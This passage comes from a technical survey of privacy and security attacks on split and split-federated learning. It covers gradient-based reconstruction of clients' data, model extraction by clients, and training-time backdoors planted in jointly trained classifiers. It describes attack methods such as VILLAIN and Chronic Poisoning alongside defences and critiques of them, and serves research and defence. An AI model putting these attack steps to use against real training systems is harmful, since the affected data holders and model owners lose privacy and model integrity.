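The fed server has no smashed data, labels or body. But it can see how each client's training changed the head, and if the head begins with a dense layer, this can reveal an input exactly. Such a layer computes u = Wx + b, where b is a list of constants called biases. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to u. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta.$$

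Dividing any row of the weight gradient by the matching entry of the bias gradient gives x, unless that entry is zero. In the small medical network, the first client's head gradient was (2, −2). If both units in the first stage also had biases, the bias gradient would be (1, −2), and dividing the head gradient by it entry by entry would give the patient's values, (2, 1).

This works exactly only after one training step on one patient. With a larger batch, the division gives a weighted mixture of the inputs, and a client that trains on its whole dataset between uploads also mixes many steps together. A server in ordinary federated learning has the complete model, so it can still guess inputs and labels, compute the gradient they would produce, and try to match the update. SplitFed's fed server lacks the body, so it would also have to guess the cut-layer gradient for each example. This probably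 makes it a weaker attacker, but Wang and colleagues' attack on SplitFed also uses the smashed data, so it doesn't measure what the fed server could do alone.

Secure aggregation hides the individual heads. In the earlier example, two clients had the heads (2.8, 2.2) and (3.4, 1.2). Suppose they agree on the secret numbers (5, −3), which the first client adds and the second subtracts. The fed server receives (7.8, −0.8) and (−1.6, 4.2). Neither pair alone reveals anything about a client's head, but their average is still (3.1, 1.7).

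The protection has gaps when few clients contribute. With only two clients, each can work out the other's head from the average and its own. If only one client changed a particular weight, the sum reveals that client's change. The protocol in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore ensures that even a malicious server learns the sum for a weight only if a minimum number of honest clients contributed to it. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes another threat, in which a client in ordinary federated learning falsifies its own updates to reconstruct its peers' data. It is unknown how well this would work when clients share only a head.

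Secure aggregation also prevents the fed server from inspecting individual heads for poisoning, and the defences that Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) tested in *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* require that inspection. It does not hide the averaged head, which is all the main server needs to invert the smashed data.

### When the tails are averaged too

In a U-shaped system, the party that averages the heads usually averages the tails as well. If that party also runs the body, it can test every possible label against the client's gradient.

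The edge server in Tang and colleagues' system is in this position. They tested the system with iDLG, a gradient-matching attack. Without a defence, the attack recovered every label, even with a VGG network of about 35 million weights. It could not recover recognisable images from the larger networks, but it used only gradients, and the edge server also has the smashed data and the head. Tang and colleagues dismiss feature-space hijacking as too complex for a network of small devices, but the edge server would do the extra work, and in one of their simulated scenarios it is a high-performance computer with a graphics card.

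Their defence adds random noise to each label before the client computes the loss, but it doesn't protect the inputs. They report a noise level that stops label recovery without reducing accuracy, measured after ten rounds of training.

Averaged tails also expose text. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* tests a server that averages heads and tails while fine-tuning language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The simplest attack runs the client's smashed data through the body and the server's copy of the tail and reads off the predicted next tokens. On counselling dialogues, the recovered text had a ROUGE-1 score (word overlap with the original, where 1 is complete overlap) of 0.65 to 0.71. The attack improved as fine-tuning went on, because training made the server's copy better at predicting the clients' text. On short banking requests, it scored only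 about 0.12. The BiSR attack, which uses both smashed data and gradients, scored 0.95 to 1.00 on every model and dataset, and adding noise to the smashed data hardly changed this.

The same paper proposes a defence called PrivPair, which gives the client a secret again by adding two small networks that the client never uploads. One alters the smashed data before upload, and the other corrects the body's output when it comes back. With PrivPair, BiSR's score fell to 0.27 or less, but its decoder had trained on unaltered smashed data. The test with many clients split them into eight groups, and each group shared one pair of networks. A dishonest member could give its group's pair to the server, which could then train a decoder against everyone in that group.

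### SplitFed's two kinds of noise

Thapa and colleagues add differential privacy to the head's training. The client computes the head's gradient g(x_i) for each of its n examples, shortens any that is longer than a limit C′, adds normally distributed noise and averages:

$$\bar g(x_i) = \frac{g(x_i)}{\max\big(1,\ \lVert g(x_i)\rVert_2 / C'\big)}, \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big(\bar g(x_i) + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C'^2 I)\Big).$$

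Clipping with a limit of 1 turns the gradient (2, −2), whose length is 2.83, into (0.71, −0.71). This limits how much any one example can change the head, and noise of strength σ hides much of the remaining effect. The client updates its head with the clipped, noisy gradient and sends the head to the fed server.

Thapa and colleagues state that adding noise to the head's weights does not stop the smashed data from leaking information to the main server, though it has some effect after the first round. Anyone who has the head also has the noisy weights. For example, if noise changes a weight from 2.8 to 2.9, a patient with a scan score of 2 produces 5.8, and someone who has the head can divide by 2.9 to recover the 2.

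They therefore add a separate noise layer inside the head, based on PixelDP, a method for protecting classifiers against manipulated inputs. It adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε′ to one layer's output. Δ is the layer's sensitivity, or how much its output can change when the input changes, and ε′ is the privacy budget, with a smaller budget giving more noise. The rest of the head processes the noisy values, so the smashed data are also noisy. Thapa and colleagues leave the detailed analysis and mathematical guarantees to future work.

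They measured how much the noise lowered accuracy on handwritten digits, using five clients and AlexNet, an older image network. With noise only in the head's training, accuracy after 50 rounds was about 78%. Adding the noise layer lowered it to 77% at ε′ = 5, 73% at 2, 64% at 1 and 40% at 0.5. Without either kind of noise, the same setup reached 96.9% within 200 rounds.

These experiments measured accuracy but didn't test whether the noise stops reconstruction. Wang and colleagues tested that on CIFAR-100 and found that their attack still worked at higher budgets and failed only at ε′ = 0.1, where accuracy fell from 51% to 39%. Budgets aren't directly comparable between networks, but the noise layer evidently has to reduce accuracy substantially before it protects the inputs. Its position may matter too. Thapa and colleagues put it after the first convolutional layer, whereas Pham, Phan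 and Chilamkurti (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, found the best balance between accuracy and privacy with noise in the client's later layers.

Wang and colleagues' own defence makes the head itself random. The client freezes the head's weights and learns a probability of keeping each one, then draws a new random selection for every batch. This stopped their attack at an accuracy of 51%. They also prove that it strengthens the guarantee from added noise, reducing a budget of ε to

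$$\ln\big((1-c^{d})\,e^{\varepsilon} + c^{d}\big),$$

where every probability lies between c and 1 − c. If d is the number of weights, the gain is negligible. With c = 0.4 and only ten weights, a budget of 1 becomes 0.9999, and a real head has many thousands of weights. The protection therefore rests on the failed attack. A server that knows the frozen weights and the probabilities could draw its own random selections and train a decoder on the results, which would be a harder test.

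### How a client can copy the body

The shared head also helps clients steal the server's part of the model. In the study by Li and colleagues, a dishonest client has the head and knows the body's architecture but not its weights. The server returns only gradients, not predictions, but the client can send any activations with any label and see the gradient it gets back.

If the body is a single layer, a few such queries reveal almost everything about it. The client can send the same activations with two different labels and subtract the gradients, which leaves the difference between two rows of the body's weights. With the weights from the earlier three-diagnosis example, this gives (−0.425, 0.155) − (0.575, −0.845) = (−1, 1), which is the second row minus the first. The predicted probabilities depend only on these row differences and on the differences between the classes' biases.

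A deeper body requires approximation. Li and colleagues designed five attacks, each of which starts from the shared head and trains a new body on top:

- **Craft-ME** starts from random noise and uses the gradients to turn it into inputs that the model classifies confidently as a chosen label. The new body trains on these.
- **GAN-ME** trains a generator to produce such inputs.
- **GM-ME** takes similar public images and trains the new body to return the same gradients as the real one.
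- **Train-ME** trains the new body on some of the real training data and makes no special queries.
- **SoftTrain-ME** also uses real training data. It queries the gradients for wrong labels to estimate how similar the classes are.

The table gives the accuracy of the stolen models on CIFAR-10 when the clients fine-tune a pretrained VGG-11. The original model's accuracy was 91.9%. The attacks that query gradients could make 100,000 queries, and those that need training data had 1,000 images.

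| Attack | Two layers on the server | Five layers | Eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | 91.6% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| GAN-ME | 91.9% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| GM-ME | 92.0% | 80.3% | 12.5% |
| Train-ME | 92.1% | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| SoftTrain-ME | 92.0% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

With five layers on the server, a client with no real images could build a model that was about 85% accurate. Train-ME did better without any special queries, so a server can't prevent it by refusing suspicious ones. A client that trained the whole network on the same 1,000 images without using the shared head reached only 49.6% accuracy, so the head accounts for most of Train-ME's success.

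The gradient attacks are much less effective when the joint model trains from scratch, because the body keeps changing between queries. In that setting, with five layers on the server, Craft-ME reached 36%, GAN-ME 40% and GM-ME 12%. (Li and colleagues' text mentions about 86% for five layers, but their table gives that figure for two.) The false inputs also lowered the joint model's accuracy by two to three points, which might alert the server. Train-ME still reached 89.9%, this time with 5,000 images.

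With eight layers on the server, the attacks largely failed. But the client then runs only three layers, whose output is easier to invert, so protecting the server's model this way would leave the clients' data more exposed. Models trained on harder tasks were also more difficult to copy. On CIFAR-100 with five server layers, Train-ME's copy was more than 20 points less accurate than the original.

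All these results assume that clients never see predictions. When Li and colleagues let clients see them, existing extraction attacks produced accurate copies of the model even with many layers on the server. In the U-shape, the server can't withhold predictions because the client runs the tail and computes them itself. The same problem arises after training in any configuration if clients need to use the finished model.

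Li and colleagues suggest defending with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the head's weights. The penalty pushes the weights towards zero and limits how much useful processing the head does for an attacker. They tested it against Train-ME with 1,000 images and five layers on the server.

| Penalty strength | Original model | Stolen model | Error of recovered inputs |
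|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 90.2% | 0.011 |
| 0.00005 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 0.027 |
| 0.0001 | 88.4% | 82.2% | 0.024 |
| 0.0002 | 85.0% | 76.5% | 0.015 |

The mildest penalty is the most attractive because it lowers the original model's performance only slightly and also makes the clients' inputs harder to recover, but the stolen model still performs within three points of the original. The strongest penalty widens that gap to 8.5 points but lowers the original's performance by nearly seven points. The server also has to rely on the clients to apply the penalty, since they train the head.

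## Poisoning and backdoors: which party can corrupt the model

A party that learns no secrets can still corrupt the joint model. Poisoning means putting false material into training, such as wrong labels, altered inputs or manipulated messages. Some poisoning lowers the model's accuracy for everyone. A backdoor makes the model assign inputs that contain a trigger to a class the attacker chose, while leaving other predictions almost unchanged. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of examples with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class, and the accuracy on examples without the trigger.

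### What each party can falsify

A party can falsify whatever it sends or runs itself, and the others can check only what reaches them.

| Configuration | Party | Can falsify | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Client | Inputs, labels, smashed data | The server, from labels that don't fit the smashed data |
| | Server | Body, gradients, reported accuracy | The client, from unusual gradients |
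| Vertical | Feature holder | Its own features, smashed data and head | The label holder, from unusual smashed data |
| | Label holder | Labels, body, gradients | Feature holders, from unusual gradients |
| U-shaped | Client | Inputs, labels, loss, tail, smashed data, gradient at the second cut | The server, from unusual smashed data or gradients, but not from the labels |
| | Server | Body, its output, gradient at the first cut | The client, from the gradients and its own loss |
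| Relay | Each client | The same as above, and the head it passes on | The next client, if the head works badly on its data |
| Split-federated | Each client | The same as above, and the head it uploads | The main server, from labels and smashed data; the fed server, from the head, unless secure aggregation hides it |
| | Fed server | The averaged head | Hardly anyone, since no client can recompute the average |

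The last column understates how hard backdoors are to notice. The honest parties don't know the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass every accuracy test.

### Vertical: the attacker has to find the right customers

In the bank and retailer's joint model, a dishonest retailer might want certain applicants to pass as safe borrowers. It supplies part of the data for every prediction, so it could easily insert a trigger at that stage. Planting the backdoor during training is harder because the bank has the labels. If the retailer added the trigger to random customers, the trigger would appear with both labels and the model would learn to ignore it. The retailer therefore has to find out which customers already have the label it wants and add the trigger only to them.

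In *Villain*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) identify customers in the target class using a single known example. Suppose the retailer knows one customer who repaid. It sends that customer's smashed data in place of another customer's and checks the gradient it receives. If the gradient stays small, the bank's label for the other customer matches the substituted data, so that customer probably repaid too. The attack, VILLAIN, then adds a faint pattern to the smashed data of the customers it has identified, and the bank's part of the model learns to associate the pattern with repayment.

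With two parties, an attacker who altered 1% of its smashed data had a success rate of 93% to 100% on four image datasets and two financial ones. Accuracy on ordinary examples fell by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

The trigger matters more than the label inference. On CIFAR-10, VILLAIN's inference was right for 96% of the examples it selected, but the backdoor worked only 24% of the time with a conventional trigger that overwrites part of the smashed data. With VILLAIN's trigger and a weaker inference method, passive model completion, the backdoor worked 79% of the time, compared with 99% for the full attack. A bank that protects its labels imperfectly may therefore still end up with a backdoored model.

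The attacker's influence shrinks as more parties contribute features. With 16 parties, the attack's success rate fell to 24% on CIFAR-10 but was still 87% on handwritten digits.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning*, object that label inference needs a lot of extra information that attackers rarely have. The objection is fair against *BadVFL* (Naseri and colleagues, 2023), which uses a set of auxiliary examples to estimate the labels and puts its trigger in the features. It is weaker against VILLAIN, which needs only one example with a known label, because a retailer can easily know one person who repaid a loan.

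An attacker with a small collection of target-class examples can also skip the inference and replace those examples' smashed data with a trigger. In *SecureSplit*, Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared these attacks on four image datasets, with one dishonest party among four. Without a defence, this replacement succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, VILLAIN 73% to 92%, and BadVFL 43% to 70%. VILLAIN's rate on CIFAR-10 was 76%, compared with 99% in Bai and colleagues' own test with four parties, so results from one network and training schedule may not carry over to another.

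Bai and colleagues also tried standard countermeasures. Adding noise to the gradients weakened the label inference only at levels that also damaged the model. At the strongest setting, smoothing the smashed data lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 76% to 68%, and the backdoor still worked 96% of the time. The bank can't identify the attacker by comparing the parties' messages, because each party sends data about different features. Bai and colleagues suggest comparing each party's messages with its own earlier ones instead.

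### U-shaped: the client marks its own work

A client in U-shaped learning has its own labels, so it can relabel the examples that carry its trigger without first inferring any labels. The server can't check the new labels because it never receives them. In relay training, the next client starts from the corrupted head and tail, so honest clients unknowingly pass on the backdoor.

Dou and colleagues tested the backdoor with ten clients, two of them malicious. Without a defence, it worked 94% of the time on CIFAR-10, 92% on handwritten digits, 87% on CINIC-10 and 72% on ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs.

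In the U-shape, a malicious server controls the body of the model but not the labels. Khan and Michalas describe two attacks that use this control. In AdvUSL, the server trains a small substitute model on a limited set of labelled examples to learn which smashed data go with which labels, then uses this knowledge to steer training towards chosen errors. In *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the server trains honestly and tampers with the body only afterwards, building in a trigger and the output it should produce, both as activations.

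Dullahan does not alter the training messages, so a client cannot detect the attack by checking gradients. The client's loss does not reveal it either, because the body of the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs.

### Can a server plant a backdoor through the gradients?

A server that runs the body for every prediction has little need for a backdoor, since it can already return any answer. Backdoors matter more when the finished model leaves the server, for example when clients run the body themselves, or when the attacker controls the server only during training. In these cases, a trigger must pass through the client's head to reach the body, so the backdoor works only if the head's output preserves the trigger.

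*On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023) tests whether the server in a vanilla configuration can plant a backdoor. The conditions favored the server, which had as much data as each client, drawn from the same dataset, knew the head's architecture, and used a large trigger of 8 × 8 pixels. In one attack, the server secretly ran an extra client with poisoned images and mixed that client's loss into the gradient it returned to the honest clients. In the other, it converted the incoming smashed data into what a backdoored head would have sent, then passed the result to the body.

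The first attack succeeded up to 100% of the time on handwritten digits. On clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, its best success rates were about 79%, mostly with a single client and the shallowest cut. Most other settings gave far lower rates. The second attack failed almost everywhere. Tajalli and colleagues concluded that split learning is highly resistant to server-side backdoors.

Their explanation is that the head is never trained on the trigger. For a weight in the head with input x, the gradient is δx, where δ is the signal from the later layers. A client that had trained on the triggered input x′ would have computed δx′ instead. To imitate that update, the server would have to multiply δ by x′/x, and it doesn't know x. They attribute the success on digits to the simplicity of the pictures, which lets the trigger pass through a few untrained layers and reach the body, where the backdoor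 recognises it. With a 4 × 4 trigger, the success rate was at most 30% even on digits.

To plant a backdoor, a server only needs the head to end up passing the trigger on. It doesn't need to copy a poisoned client's updates exactly, which, by this argument, it can't do. Feature-space hijacking had already shown how far false gradients can steer a head.

*Chronic Poisoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) takes that route. The server first uses the body to train a substitute head on a small dataset that includes triggered images. It then adjusts the substitute and the body together until the backdoor works well. Finally, it uses a discriminator, as in hijacking, to produce gradients that push the client's head towards outputs like the substitute's. Unlike in hijacking, the gradients also include the loss of the real task, so the client's head keeps learning to classify.

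The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 cut after its first block, with ten clients. The server had at most 2,500 images in each case.

| Dataset | Backdoor success | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.8% | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Clothing | 97.4% | 92.6% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8% | 93.9% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.2% | 56.1% | 51.4% |

Yu and colleagues' attack differs from Tajalli and colleagues' attacks mainly in what the gradients train the head to do. Yu and colleagues trained the head to imitate a model, whereas Tajalli and colleagues used a classification loss that didn't specify how the head should encode a trigger. Tajalli and colleagues also used random pixels as the trigger, while Yu and colleagues used a plain white square, which filters trained on ordinary photographs probably pass on more readily. Moving one more block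 to the client raised Yu and colleagues' success rate on every dataset, whereas a deeper cut mostly weakened the earlier attacks. Yu and colleagues suggest that a larger head has more room to encode the trigger.

The attack lowers accuracy by about five points. Clients might not notice, because they have no honest run to compare with and a vanilla server can misreport the accuracy. Yu and colleagues call the server semi-honest, but it sends false gradients, which clients could look for. The hijacking detectors check for gradients that don't depend on the labels, but in this attack they still partly do. Yu and colleagues didn't test any detector, so their claim that clients can't see the attack is unproven. A later attack, *IBAS* (2025), also changes the gradients, but indirectly, by modifying the activations on the server.

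### Split-federated: a smaller head limits only some attacks

In federated learning, a malicious client can falsify every weight of the model. Khan and colleagues argue that split-federated learning is safer because a client uploads only the model's head, which has fewer weights to falsify. In their test, 20% of the clients were malicious, knew the honest clients' updates, and pushed the average as far off as they could. As a defense, the fed server used a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values for each weight before averaging. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost.

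| Network and data | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 9.1 | 29.4 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 14.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| Small network, handwritten characters | 0 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

Khan and colleagues summarise this as a loss five times smaller than in federated learning. That holds for AlexNet at the shallowest cut, but VGG-11's loss is only about three times smaller there, and at the deepest cut it is almost the same as in federated learning. Taking the median of the updates instead of a trimmed mean reduced the loss, most for AlexNet at the deepest cut, where it fell from 41.4 points to 29.1. But the median helped federated learning too, so both models still lost about as much at the deepest cut as they did in federated learning.

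The experiment also does not test attacks on the body, which a client can corrupt by altering its smashed data, without changing its head. In the small medical network from earlier, an honest client sends (6, 2) with label 1, and the gradient for the two weights of the second stage is (12, 4). If the client multiplies its smashed data by ten, the gradient becomes (2,280, 760). The main server could easily detect values that large, but the fed server could not detect the attack by checking the heads. The size of the head therefore limits attacks on the head but not on the body. Khan and colleagues list altered smashed data as an attack still to be tried. MISA, which Khan and Michalas include in their review, poisons both parts of the model.

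False labels also affect the model's body. In *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, Ismail and Shukla (2023) had malicious clients relabel their own data. The experiments used ten clients for handwritten digits and five for heartbeat recordings. The attack did the most damage when the malicious clients gave all their examples the same label.

| Data | Layers on the client | Accuracy without attack | 20% malicious | 40% malicious |
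|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 of 10 | 96.5% | 95.9% | 89.9% |
| Digits | 4 of 10 | 96.5% | 94.9% | 86.1% |
| Heartbeats | 2 of 6 | 88.9% | 87.0% | 33.9% |
| Heartbeats | 3 of 6 | 88.9% | about 75% | 26.5% |

A smaller head again reduced the damage, but it didn't protect the heartbeat model when two of the five clients were malicious. Relabelling just one class did less harm overall. With two malicious clients, heartbeat accuracy at the shallower cut fell to 83.2%.

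These clients did not try to hide. The main server receives the labels in this configuration, so a hospital that reported the same type of heartbeat for every patient would stand out immediately. In a U-shaped version, the server wouldn't have the labels to check.

### What the server can filter out

Two recent defences run on the server and look for malicious clients. They assume the server is honest, so they don't protect clients from a malicious one.

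SafeSplit (2025) defends U-shaped relay training. The server can't see the client's labels, but it holds the body of the model, so it can check how the body's weights have changed after each client's turn. If the change looks malicious, the server returns to an earlier version of the model so that the next client doesn't build on a corrupted one.

SecureSplit, the defence by Dou and colleagues, examines the smashed data instead. For vertical learning, the server joins the parties' smashed data for each example, compresses the result to two numbers, and then expands these again in a way that exaggerates small differences. It takes the median of all the examples as the centre and finds the smallest radius R around it that contains half of them. To avoid throwing away too many honest examples, it enlarges the radius to

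$$R_{adp} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha + \sigma}\right)R$$

and trains only on what lies inside. Here σ is the variance of the transformed data, which tends to grow under attack, so the filter becomes stricter when the data look suspicious. With α at 1.5, as in the experiments, the radius grows by at most two thirds.

With one malicious party among four, SecureSplit kept the success rate of every attack tested at 9% or less on all four image datasets, and accuracy stayed about as high as without a defence. On CIFAR-10, it cut VILLAIN's success rate from 76% to 6%. VFLIP, an earlier defence for vertical learning, left that rate at 17% and lowered accuracy by eight points. SecureSplit's transformation is essential. When Dou and colleagues skipped it and kept the half of the original smashed data closest to the median, VILLAIN still succeeded 61% of the time.

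The filter relies on honest examples lying close together around one centre. This may not suit the bank, because defaulters are rare and the centre would lie among the customers who repaid. The filter could then discard honest examples from defaulters, which the model needs to learn from. Each of the four test datasets contains ten classes of pictures, so they don't show how serious this problem is.

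Dou and colleagues also adapted SecureSplit to the U-shaped relay and compared it with SafeSplit when two of the ten clients were malicious. The table gives the backdoor's success rate.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette | Handwritten digits | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| SafeSplit | 32% | 15% | 23% | 27% |
| SecureSplit | 4% | 6% | 5% | 8% |

This comparison comes from the designers of one of the two defences and covers only one type of backdoor. The two defences also cover different attacks. A client that changes only its labels sends ordinary smashed data, so SecureSplit has little to detect. But the wrong labels still change the body's weights, which SafeSplit examines.

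There is little evidence that SecureSplit protects against an attacker who knows how it works. Dou and colleagues tested such an attacker by letting it search for the strongest trigger that still falls inside the radius. The backdoor worked 5% to 8% of the time with one malicious party among four, and 14% of the time on CIFAR-10 with three among eight. But this attacker adjusts only the trigger's strength. It doesn't look for a different pattern that would stay close to the honest examples after the transformation, which is the obvious next step for a determined attacker.

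## Where to place the cut and how many parties to admit

Moving the cut changes the risk to every asset in a split-learning system, but it doesn't move all the risks in the same direction.

| | Cut nearer the input | Cut nearer the output |
|---|---|---|
| Client's inputs | Easier to recover from the smashed data | Usually harder to recover |
| Labels, if the client must not learn them | The head reveals less about them | The head reveals more about them |
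| Server's part of the model | The client has less of the network and copies the rest less accurately | The client has more of it and copies the rest more accurately |
| Damage from a falsified head | Smaller | Larger |
| Client's computation | Less | More |

Only the first row favours a deep cut, so how much depth really protects the inputs matters a great deal.

### How much a deeper cut protects the inputs

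Zhu and colleagues ran SDAR, their passive attack, at four cuts of ResNet-20, a network with nine building blocks. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 in the vanilla configuration. The shares of arithmetic follow from the layer sizes.

| Blocks on the client | Client's share of the weights | Client's share of the arithmetic | Values sent per image | SDAR's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 45% | 8,192 | 0.0084 |
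| 5 | 18% | 56% | 8,192 | 0.0118 |
| 6 | 24% | 68% | 8,192 | 0.0140 |
| 7 | 46% | 77% | 4,096 | 0.0212 |

Three more blocks multiplied the mean squared error by 2.5. The typical error per pixel rose from 9% of the brightness range to 15%, and the images remained recognisable. A plain grey square would have a mean squared error of about 0.06, or a typical error of about 24%.

The largest increase came between blocks six and seven, where the output also shrinks by half. The same step gave the largest increase for ResNet-20 on the other three image datasets tested. Some of the protection that seems to come from depth may therefore come from sending fewer numbers.

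Zhu and colleagues stopped the main test at seven blocks because with more, the client would have more weights than the server. They also tried eight and nine. With nine, the client runs every convolutional layer and the server keeps 650 weights, yet the attack's error was still falling when training ended. They conclude that a deeper cut is not a viable defence. (Even with nine blocks, the client still sends 4,096 values, because the averaging step that reduces them to 64 is on the server. Moving that step to the client would cost almost nothing, but they didn't test it.)

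The type of network mattered about as much as the cut. Without ResNet's shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers, SDAR's error with four blocks was 0.0144, about the same as with six blocks when the shortcuts were kept. Khan and Michalas cite another experiment in which adding convolutional layers to the client's head only slightly reduced the correlation between the smashed data and the input.

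### Why a wider head leaks more

The width of a head is the number of values it outputs. Suppose a patient has two private values, x₁ and x₂, and the server knows the head's weights. If the head sends only 3x₁ + 2x₂ = 8, many pairs of values fit. If it also sends x₁ − x₂ = 1, the server can solve for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. A third output would add nothing new about this patient, but it would help the server correct for noise or for errors in its copy of the head.

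Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely one can estimate an unknown quantity, makes this exact. Assume that the server sees f(x) plus random noise with variance σ² in each value. The information about x is then

$$F = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}J^{\top}J = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \nabla f_i(x)\,\nabla f_i(x)^{\top},$$

where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and f_i is the i-th output. An estimate of x that is right on average can't have a smaller variance than the inverse of F. Each additional output adds a term to the sum that can't be negative, so it can only help the attacker. With a single input and the output 3x, the variance is at least σ²/9. Adding a second output, 2x, lowers this limit to σ²/13.

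*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) turns F into a single score for a whole head. For ResNet-18, the score and the quality of the reconstructed images rose with the number of channels. Depth had a weaker and less regular effect. On VGG-9, moving the cut from the fifth layer to the sixth reduced leakage, but moving it from the third to the fourth could increase it, because the fourth layer is wider. The score had a correlation of 0.99 with the error of a real attack, though over only four cuts per network. The score also depends on assumed noise that an ordinary head doesn't add. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) proposed a simpler score of this kind but leaves open whether it applies to attacks other than reconstruction.

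Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of width by halving and doubling the number of filters in every layer. SDAR recovered images better from wider networks on all four datasets, although the effect was less clear for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. At the standard width, seven blocks turn each image into 64 grids of 8 × 8 values, or 4,096 values in total, a third more than the image's 3,072. Half the filters would give 2,048. Earlier attacks were often tested on easier targets. Gao and Zhang, for example, tested PCAT on a network with up to 512 filters and at most four convolutional layers on the client.

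These results count against the expectation of Thapa and colleagues that enough nodes in the head's fully connected layers would protect the inputs, because additional nodes at the cut give SDAR more information. The comparison is indirect because Zhu and colleagues used convolutional heads. Also, nodes added before the cut don't enlarge the output, so a large head can still send few values. Cihangiroglu and colleagues go further by compressing the output instead of lengthening the head.

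### Depth protects less when the head is public

Many systems start from a pretrained model, so the server knows the head's weights. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) attacks CLIP, a public image encoder with twelve layers, under this assumption. The attack steers an image generator until the head's output for a generated picture matches the smashed data. The table compares it with LM, an older attack that also searches for a matching image but has no pretrained generator. The scores measure structural similarity at several scales, averaged over 30 images, where 1 is a perfect copy.

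| Cut after layer | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| DRAG | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A designer who tested only LM would have concluded that the last cut was fairly safe. But DRAG's advantage at that cut depends on its generator. Its score at layer 12 fell to 0.40 when the generator was trained only on pictures of bedrooms.

CLIP's design helps explain why a deeper cut adds so little protection. Every layer outputs 768 values for each of 196 image patches, or 150,528 in total, exactly as many as a 224 × 224 colour picture contains. Language models also keep the output the same size from layer to layer, and moving the cut in GPT-2 from layer 3 to layer 6 only reduced the share of recovered tokens from 97% to 94%.

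### Do labels become clearer with depth?

In vertical learning, a deeper cut also gives the retailer a head that reveals more about the bank's labels. Liu and colleagues studied this effect in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (March 2026). For each layer's output T, they estimated the mutual information with the label Y,

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid T),$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | T) is what remains once T is known. With ten equally common labels, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. A layer that determines the label exactly has 3.32 bits of mutual information with it, and a layer unrelated to it has none.

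Liu and colleagues used five image datasets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CINIC-10, house numbers and German traffic signs), each with a different type of head. The estimates generally rose from layer to layer, but they fell within the heads for handwritten digits with several feature holders. The highest value in the body was between 13 and 307 times the highest value in the head. They conclude that the heads mostly extract features, while the body connects these features to labels.

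They also offer a proof that the information must rise. It treats the network as a chain X → T₁ → … → Y, in which X is the input, each T is a layer's output and Y is the true label. The proof begins by splitting the information that X and T₁ together contain about Y in two ways:

$$I(T_1;Y) + I(X;Y\mid T_1) = I(X;Y) + I(T_1;Y\mid X).$$

In their chain, X adds no information about Y once T₁ is known, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Y) ≤ I(T₁;Y). They repeat the argument for the later layers of the head and for the layers of the body. To get from the heads to the body, they use the fact that the joined outputs of all heads contain at least as much information about the label as the output of any one head.

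The chain is wrong for true labels. A customer has or hasn't defaulted before the network sees the record, and T₁ is computed from X alone. The correct order is therefore Y → X → T₁, and the data-processing inequality gives the opposite result, I(T₁;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). A head that outputs zero for everyone reveals nothing about defaults, however informative the purchase records are. Even if one accepts the assumption, an ordinary deterministic head makes the last term zero as well, so the information would stay constant rather than rise.

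Later layers can't recover label information that an earlier layer has lost. Tishby and Zaslavsky had already stated this limit in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), which Liu and colleagues cite as an inspiration. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) likewise distinguishes the two chains, on the grounds that a network can't change how its inputs and targets are related. Information can increase only where the body joins the outputs of several feature holders, because the body then has data that no single head had.

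*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers an explanation for the measured rise, using the example of an encrypted message. In principle the message contains all the information in the original text, but a reader can use it only after decrypting it. Computation can therefore create usable information even though it can't create mutual information. A network's later layers similarly arrange the data so that a simple method can separate the classes, and an estimate from a limited number of examples probably rises as a result. An attacker with 40 known labels also relies on the classes being easy to separate, so the practical warning about deep heads holds even without the proof.

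### What happens when the labels change

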